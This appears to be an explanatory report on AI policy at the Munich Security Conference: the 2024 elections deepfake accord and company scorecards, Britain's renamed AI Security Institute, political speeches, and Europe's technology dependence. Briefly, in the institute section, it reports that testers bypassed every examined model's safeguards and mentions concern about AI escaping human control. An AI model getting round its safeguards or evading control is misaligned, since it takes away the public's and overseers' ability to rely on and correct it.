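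The next defence is a mark that shows where the clip came from. Many signatories support C2PA, a standard for attaching a signed record of origin to a file. That record is lost if the forger plays the clip aloud and re-records it with a phone. A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the sound, but CyberScoop reported that experts warned watermarks were still immature and easy to bypass. ElevenLabs also offers a public classifier, which estimates whether its own tools generated a recording. A negative result does not prove the recording is genuine, because another company's tool may have produced it.

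Then the platforms have to act. Meta labelled images automatically when it detected industry markers, but for realistic audio it required the person posting to disclose the use of AI, which a forger won't do. Meta would therefore depend on user reports, its own systems and outside fact-checkers. If the fact-checkers rated the clip false or altered, Meta would show it to fewer people and add an explanation. TikTok's stricter policy was to remove misleading AI content about public figures once it found it. X prohibited manipulated media likely to cause widespread confusion and pointed to Community Notes, in which users write corrections and vote on them. The Brennan Center (2025), a left-leaning American think tank, describes the TikTok and X policies in its company evaluations.

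Under the fifth commitment, the companies were "exploring pathways" to share technical signals, so if Meta identified the clip first, it had no duty to alert TikTok or ask ElevenLabs about the voice, let alone within hours. This is the most serious gap with two days left before a vote. McAfee had released a detector that warns listeners of AI-generated audio in videos, but it worked only on certain new PCs and would not have helped someone who heard the clip on a phone.

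### The critics in 2024

O'Brien and Swenson (2024), in *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*, called the accord largely symbolic and suggested that its vagueness had helped to attract so many different companies. X was a surprising signatory because Musk had sharply cut its moderation teams. Clegg defended the loose wording, saying that each company "quite rightly" had its own content policies and that nobody in the industry believed in playing "whack-a-mole" with everything that might mislead someone.

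The advocacy group Free Press used the phrase "empty promises" in the subtitle of its *Big Tech's Voluntary Accord* (2024). The Brennan Center called the promises "entirely unenforceable" and complained that they included no way to measure progress. Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, thought the accord was a positive step but wanted platforms to stop recommending posts mainly for the engagement they attract. That would also reduce the spread of cheapfakes, which the accord does little about.

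Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, replied that such criticisms were valid but beside the point, because nobody had a complete solution and there was no time to put binding global rules in place before the year's elections. This is a good answer to those who wanted a law, but a weak one to the complaint about measurement. The companies could have agreed in February, without any legislation, to publish how many fakes they found and how quickly they acted.

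In May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The commitments cover risks from the most capable general-purpose models, well beyond elections. In the Munich Security Conference's *MSC Welcomes the "Frontier AI Safety Commitments"* (2024), Christoph Heusgen, then the conference's chairman, praised their transparency and accountability. The conference called them a welcome complement to its own accord, which was weak on both.

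### What happened in the elections

In October 2024, the MSC published its own assessment, *AI-pocalypse Now?*, in which Randolf Carr and Paula Köhler concluded that AI disinformation had so far had a negligible impact on that year's elections. Campaigns in India, Pakistan and Indonesia had used AI heavily, but mostly to let politicians speak in languages they did not know, from prison or, in a few cases, after their death. In Taiwan, deepfake videos spread an invented "secret history" of the outgoing president, but they were quickly exposed.

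Carr and Köhler based their conclusion partly on a comparison of election results with opinion polls, which gave no clear sign that AI had changed the outcome of an election. This comparison would reveal a large effect, but polls can easily be wrong by two or three points, so it would not detect a fake that moved one percent of voters in a close race.

They offered four explanations. New laws and company measures, including the accord, had probably made deception harder, although early evidence suggested that the companies' efforts were "somewhat piecemeal". Campaign professionals feared for their reputations, most voters had already made up their minds, and older methods such as misleading edits still worked well enough. The last three explanations would apply even without the accord, so the quiet year is weak evidence about whether it worked.

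The two analysts also warned that AI companions people trust might become more persuasive than any video, and that a flood of mediocre AI content might drive people away from political news. Politicians can also dismiss real recordings as fakes, which researchers call the "liar's dividend". One Indian candidate dismissed a clip that fact-checkers found to be authentic.

The analysis covered events only to September. Romania's Constitutional Court later annulled a presidential election over evidence of Russian interference and cited the extensive use of AI, according to Just Security. The ruling does not show how many votes AI changed, but it makes the "negligible" finding look premature.

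### Whether the companies kept their promises

The fullest review is the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). It draws on three sets of company statements: replies to a letter from US senator Mark Warner in May 2024, updates for the accord's website that September, and replies to the Brennan Center's own request in December. Eighty-five percent of the companies gave Warner some information, but fewer than half responded on each of the other two occasions. Each company's rating on a commitment is the best it earned from any of its statements.

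| Company | Met | Partly met | Not met or no information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| ElevenLabs | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Meta | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Microsoft | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| TikTok | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Stability AI | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| X | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| NetApp | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The scores measure how fully a company described its work. According to the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the reviewers assumed good faith and did not independently check any claim. Before they combined the three rounds, about two-thirds of the "not met" ratings went to companies that had submitted nothing. A company would score badly if it had good safeguards but did not report them, and skilled public affairs staff would help a company score well. Google's perfect score is therefore weak evidence that it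 stopped deepfakes, though X's low score at least shows that X did not account for its promises.

Some of the companies' evidence had little to do with elections. LG AI Research, for example, reported on a chatbot that cites its sources and is meant to make LG's employees more productive. Microsoft reported more than 150 training sessions for people in politics. TikTok said it had found over 97 percent of the videos it removed under its integrity rules before anyone reported them. That percentage covers only videos TikTok removed, so it does not measure how many fakes stayed up.

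The accord's definition left out text, so chatbots' written answers fell outside its scope. OpenAI and Anthropic had separately promised to send voters with certain questions to reliable election websites, but Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reported that they were struggling to do so. Research cited by Just Security found that leading chatbots gave incorrect information in over a third of their answers to election questions.

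### After 2024

The commitments expired at the end of 2024. TrueMedia, which had offered journalists free deepfake detection, closed in January 2025 and released its technology for others to use. Shortly before Germany's election, Just Security urged the companies to replace the accord with permanent commitments, including steady staffing of safety teams, published enforcement figures and data access for independent researchers. The Brennan Center wanted signatories of any future accord to pay into a common fund for independent audits.

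The Munich Security Conference (MSC) brought signatories of the accord together with politicians in Rio de Janeiro in November 2024. In February 2025 it co-hosted a roundtable in Munich, where 25 people from companies, politics, universities and civil society discussed the accord and the future of AI in elections. The MSC's page on the accord lists no renewed pledge after that meeting.

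## 2025 and 2026: AI security, autonomous systems in war and Europe's dependence on American technology

On 14 February 2025, the first day of that year's conference, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced in Munich that he was renaming the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. In this debate, "safety" usually covers harm from AI systems in general, while "security" stresses national security threats and deliberate misuse.

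Kyle said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that the new name matched what most people would expect such an institute to do. Its scientists were studying whether AI could help someone develop chemical or biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. A new team would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, on criminal uses of AI. The institute would test models from any country, whether or not they were openly released.

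Kyle supported this with some of the institute's findings. In 2024, AI models had for the first time performed at PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions. Testers had also found ways around the safeguards of every model they examined. The second finding is more worrying, because criminals can probably get around the safeguards too. Answering exam questions is a long way from making a weapon, which also takes materials and laboratory skill.

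He also said the institute's staff were "not looking into freedom of speech" and were not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination.

### What changed besides the name

According to the government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name changed little about the institute's work. It quotes Kyle as saying that the work "won't change", and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, as saying that the focus had been on security from the start. If they were right, the government had replaced a misleading name with a more accurate one.

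The trade press saw a bigger shift. eWeek wrote that the government was putting national security ahead of broader social harms. SC Media UK noted that Michelle Donelan, a minister in the previous government, had described the institute as working on advanced AI safety "for the public interest", a wider purpose than stopping attackers and criminals.

There is a good case for the institute's wider purpose. Suppose officials assess benefit claims with the help of a model that wrongly rejects more applicants from one ethnic group. Thousands of people may lose money even though nobody has attacked or misused the model. Britain has other regulators for discrimination and data protection, so the institute need not do everything, but they lack a large team of AI scientists who already work with the leading developers.

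The institute still worried about AI systems escaping human control, although its new name could suggest otherwise. In his speech, Kyle cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on risks that come from the models themselves, and said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". The press release mentions only weapons, cyberattacks and crime, so anyone who read it without the speech would have been misled about the institute's concerns.

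Kyle promised companies that testing would not be a "barrier to market access". The institute can therefore find that a model is dangerous but cannot keep it off the market. He also said that the government could not discuss the results of its security tests publicly but would share them with allies. Secrecy makes sense for instructions on evading a safeguard, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the institute is doing its job.

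On the same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, to explore how AI could improve public services. The British government was thus testing Anthropic's models for risks while considering using them more. The agreement was the work of a new unit called "Sovereign AI", even though Anthropic is an American company.

### Vance's speech

US Vice President JD Vance also spoke on 14 February, and his speech got far more attention than Kyle's. He talked about free speech, elections and migration, and said that the threat to Europe that worried him most came "from within". The transcript, *Remarks by the Vice President at the Munich Security Conference* (Vance, 2025), doesn't mention AI. People sometimes remember the speech as being about AI, probably because Vance had argued against heavy AI regulation at a summit in Paris three days earlier.

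Vance discussed technology only in connection with online speech. He accused EU officials of planning to shut down social media during civil unrest, and the Biden administration of bullying platforms into censoring "so-called misinformation". He also attacked the annulment of Romania's presidential election, saying it was based on an intelligence agency's "flimsy suspicions" and pressure from neighbouring countries. He argued that a democracy wasn't very strong to begin with if a foreign state could destroy it with a few hundred thousand dollars of digital advertising.

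Vance did not mention that Romania's Constitutional Court had also cited the extensive use of AI. His argument depends on the assumption that a cheap campaign must be weak, which is less safe because AI lets a small team produce a lot of convincing material for little money. His call for better evidence before a court cancels an election was more defensible.

The AI Elections Accord had expired six weeks before the speech, and an administration that regarded "misinformation" as an ugly, Soviet-era word was unlikely to press American companies to renew it.

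### The 2025 argument over regulation

Other speakers did discuss AI that weekend. Mike Gallagher, a former Republican congressman who ran Palantir's defence business, said that the days of "genuflecting to Brussels" were over. He argued that the EU could no longer use its market size to set the pace for everyone else, and that its approach to regulation might leave it on the losing side of a cold war over technology. *MSC 2025* (Ermert, 2025) also reports that Ekaterina Zaharieva, the EU's research commissioner, replied that the EU had 5 percent of the world's people and 25 percent of its researchers, though she conceded that many start-ups leave for the United States. Her figures do not quite address Gallagher's complaint, which was about what Europe does with its talent.

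On 15 February, a panel discussed how AI would affect democracy. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security lists the speakers as its president, Claudia Plattner; Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technological sovereignty; Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs; and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies.

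Plattner wanted to ban accounts run by bots, label AI-generated content and let people sign what they publish, so that others could check where it came from. The cryptography for this was "peanuts", she said, but the companies would have to cooperate. Walker objected that labels can backfire. According to studies he mentioned, people who get used to seeing AI labels assume that anything without one is true, so a forger who leaves off the label gains credibility. This is a serious problem for labels. It is less of a problem for signatures, which let a broadcaster prove that a clip is its own. (Walker also sat on the conference's Security Innovation Board, so he was hardly an outside guest.)

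Kak was more worried about who controls AI. A few platforms had dominated the internet for a decade, and she did not want them to dominate AI as well. She urged European regulators not to give in to the new American administration, and said it was dangerous to treat every limit on American technology companies as a gift to China. Virkkunen agreed that market concentration hurts innovation. The Commission was defending its right to regulate, but at a separate cybersecurity conference in Munich she had already promised to simplify the EU's digital laws and to check the AI Act for overlaps with other rules.

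### Side events on AI in war

In 2018 the conference's public event on autonomous weapons centred on whether to ban them. By 2025, speakers at side events discussed how armies were already using autonomous systems.

The Transatlantic Dialogue Center, a Ukrainian think tank, held one such event on 14 February 2025 with a German association for young people interested in NATO. More than 100 people came to discuss Ukraine's experience with autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, according to the Transatlantic Dialogue Center (2025). The difference between the two matters a good deal in Ukraine. A pilot may fly a drone towards a tank, lock on to it and let software steer the last few hundred metres, so the attack succeeds even if jamming cuts the radio link. Because a person chose the target, the drone does not meet the usual definition of an autonomous weapon.

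The Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence at the Technical University of Munich co-hosted another side event that day, a panel on AI and the protection of civilians. The speakers included Hichem Khadhraoui, who runs the Center for Civilians in Conflict, and Eirini Ntoutsi, a professor at the German armed forces' university in Munich (IEAI, 2025). The moderator, Caitlin Corrigan, began with the human toll of recent conflicts.

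A year later, the same institute held a side event on how cyber weapons, AI and autonomous systems might make deterrence more or less stable. The panel included Lauren Kahn, who studies military AI at Georgetown University (IEAI, 2026). At another official side event, a senior NATO representative from Lithuania and the founder of a Ukrainian defence fund discussed what the alliance could learn from Ukraine's battlefield inventions, according to Silverado Policy Accelerator's *Key Engagements at the 62nd Annual Munich Security Conference*.

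The war in Ukraine is the obvious reason the subject has changed since 2018. Few governments wanted to discuss giving up a type of weapon that a country under invasion was using to defend itself. At the 2026 conference, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that drones were inflicting about 80 percent of battlefield damage on both sides. That figure includes drones that a pilot steers by video for the whole flight, so it does not measure how much of the fighting is autonomous.

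### What European leaders said about dependence in 2026

By February 2026 European leaders were openly discussing how far they could still rely on the United States. Von der Leyen (2026) took the strongest position in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Munich Security Conference 2026*: "Europe must become more independent – there is no other choice." She applied this to "digital tech" as well as defence, energy, trade and raw materials, and wanted the EU to use its policies on data and technology platforms more assertively to protect its security. But she denied that independence would weaken the bond with Washington, and argued that a stronger Europe would make a stronger alliance.

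Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had opened the conference the day before. In *Speech by the Federal Chancellor at the Munich Security Conference* (Merz, 2026), he said that Germany was reducing one-sided dependencies on raw materials, key products and technologies, and that AI would play "a key role" among the technologies in which it wanted to lead. He said Europeans' disproportionate dependence on the United States was their own fault. But he rejected "knee-jerk" calls to write off the Americans as partners, because the great powers were changing the world faster than Europe could strengthen itself.

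Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, was more cautious. In *PM speech during the Munich Security Conference*, he warned against pretending that Europe could simply replace all American capabilities. He proposed "diversifying and decreasing some dependencies" and moving from over-dependence to interdependence. He was talking mainly about defence, but mentioned AI when he offered to combine Britain's strengths in defence, technology and AI with Europe's to build a shared industrial base.

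France's president, Emmanuel Macron, argued that Europe must become a geopolitical power, according to The Next Web's *Munich 2026* (2026).

### Xiao Qian's reading

In *Munich in the Age of AI*, Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, saw a turning point in these speeches (Xiao, 2026). Xiao argues that in 2024 the Biden administration used cooperation on AI safety to hold the Atlantic alliance together. The two sides set up safety institutes, compared ways of testing models and coordinated their limits on chip exports to China. In 2025 the emphasis moved from safety to security. Britain renamed its safety institute, and the United States did the same a few months later. By 2026, in Xiao's account, European leaders cared less about coordinating with Washington and more about building up their own technology.

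Xiao gives four reasons. Europe depends heavily on American companies for advanced chips, cloud computing and large AI models. Governments now treat data centres and chip supplies as matters of national security. Vance's 2025 speech made the alliance seem less reliable. The Trump administration works closely with large technology companies, whereas the EU distrusts them and prefers to regulate. She also points to a non-binding resolution from January 2026, in which the European Parliament asked the Commission to assess and reduce Europe's dependence on foreign chips, cloud services, software and AI.

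The speeches partly support Xiao's account. Von der Leyen called for independence in digital technology, and Merz promised to cut technological dependencies. Xiao also says that Europe is not breaking with the United States, which fits what all three leaders said. After hearing the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, von der Leyen told a moderator that she was "very much reassured", according to 1848's *Panel discussion at the Munich Security Conference 2026* (2026).

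But Xiao makes AI more central than the leaders did. None of the three named chips, cloud computing or AI models as areas where Europe relies too much on American companies. Starmer's "dependencies" were mostly military, and Xiao goes further than his words when she summarizes him as calling for greater self-reliance in technology. Her best example is Macron, who she reports wanted a "Europe First" approach in key industries, including AI.

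These speeches also give little support to her claim that the EU treats AI security mainly as a matter of rights, privacy and social stability. Von der Leyen presented AI as a technology that has military uses and that companies should bring to market quickly. Merz complained that European standards must not "bind us in shackles". The AI Act does protect rights, but neither leader defended it there.

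The dates in the Beijing scholar's account are also too neat, because European governments wanted their own capacity well before 2026. The EU's Chips Act, in force since September 2023, already aimed to mobilise €43 billion of public and private investment by 2030. China would benefit from a Europe less closely tied to Washington, which is a reason to check the account against the transcripts but not to dismiss it.

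### The companies' answer

American technology companies had an interest in this debate because European governments are large customers. On 13 February 2026, a group of companies launched the Trusted Tech Alliance at the conference. Microsoft (2026) counts 16 members, but the Trusted Tech Alliance press release lists 15. They include the AI developers Anthropic and Cohere, three large American cloud providers (Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft) and European companies such as Ericsson, Nokia, Saab and SAP.

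The members agreed to five principles covering areas including corporate governance, secure development and security standards for suppliers. Under this approach, customers should judge a technology company by its conduct rather than its country of origin. This is sensible for governments worried about careless suppliers, but it does less for those worried about the US government, because a contract with a cloud company cannot stop Washington from ordering that company to cut off a customer.

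Some companies also sell products meant to give customers more control. Walker (2026) says in *Resilience in the AI era* that the German armed forces and the British defence ministry use an "air-gapped" version of Google's cloud, which runs on computers with no connection to the internet. Such a system should keep working if the link to America breaks, but the customer would still depend on Google for new models and software updates. Wolfgang Dierker of SAP said in Munich that demand for "sovereign" cloud and AI services was rising, although people still disagreed about what the word meant.

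Dierker was speaking at a discussion that the American media company GZERO organised in partnership with Microsoft. At the same event, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that AI was speeding up both cyberattacks and the defence against them. GZERO Media's *Security in a fragmented world* (2026) summarises his argument that ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's files and demand money, now use AI, so less skilled criminals can join in. He argued that defenders were working together more closely, but that responses to attacks had often been "too timid". He wanted governments to identify attackers more firmly and impose consequences on them.

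Walker was more optimistic. He wrote that AI gives an advantage to defenders who use it. His example was LetsData, a Ukrainian start-up that scans millions of media and social media posts for early signs of influence campaigns. It once had to train a separate model for every language and platform, but AI has made the work much faster and cheaper. This is good evidence that AI helps defenders, but not that it helps them more than attackers, who get cheaper tools too. Both men work for companies that sell protection against the attacks they describe.

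### How prominent AI was

The Next Web wrote that cyber threats and AI were "no longer peripheral" at the 2026 conference. It added that much of the discussion took place at side events and at the Munich Cyber Security Conference, a separate meeting held just before the main one. The Record reported that Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, spoke at the cyber conference in 2025 about using AI to warn people of Chinese disinformation before it spreads. In 2026 the digital ministers met there, a block away from the heads of government, according to CircleID's *Munich Cybersecurity Conference 2026* (2026).

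Szarkowski (2026), in *In Munich, MSC attendees consider future of “wrecking-ball” politics*, expected the 2026 main stage to focus on European security, the transatlantic alliance and regional conflicts. The organisers' own list of topics, which Climate Diplomacy reproduces, ended with "the security implications of technological advances". AI did have a place in the main programme, including a slot on the first day in 2026. But the leaders who filled the hall said very little about it:

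| Speech | Mentions of AI | What the speaker said about it |
|---|---|---|
| Vance, 2025 | 0 | |
| Merz, 2026 | 1 | It will play a key role in future technologies |
| Von der Leyen, 2026 | 2 | It has military uses; it can help different armies' equipment work together |
| Starmer, 2026 | 1 | Britain should combine its strengths in AI with Europe's |

AI was therefore mostly a subject for panels and side events. Kyle's speech was the main exception, but he was a technology minister announcing a change at his own institute.

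Walker and Smith spoke most visibly among the technology executives, and both took part in 2025 and 2026. They handle their companies' dealings with governments rather than run the teams that build AI models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a statement for Kyle's press release in 2025, and his company joined the Trusted Tech Alliance in 2026, but neither required him to appear in Munich.

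The Munich Security Report had no separate chapter on technology in 2025 or 2026, whereas the 2024 edition had a full chapter on chips and AI. The 2025 edition had chapters on individual powers, such as the United States, China and India.

Public concern does not seem to have determined which chapters the reports included. Concern about AI rose steeply in the 2024 Munich Security Index, yet the next two reports had no technology chapter. For the index, pollsters survey about 1,000 people in each of the G7 countries, Brazil, China, India and South Africa. Respondents judge how serious each risk is overall, whether it is growing, how much damage it would do, how soon it might happen and how well prepared their country is. The MSC combines the answers into a single score, so a risk can rise in the index because people feel less prepared for it, even if they do not think it is more dangerous.
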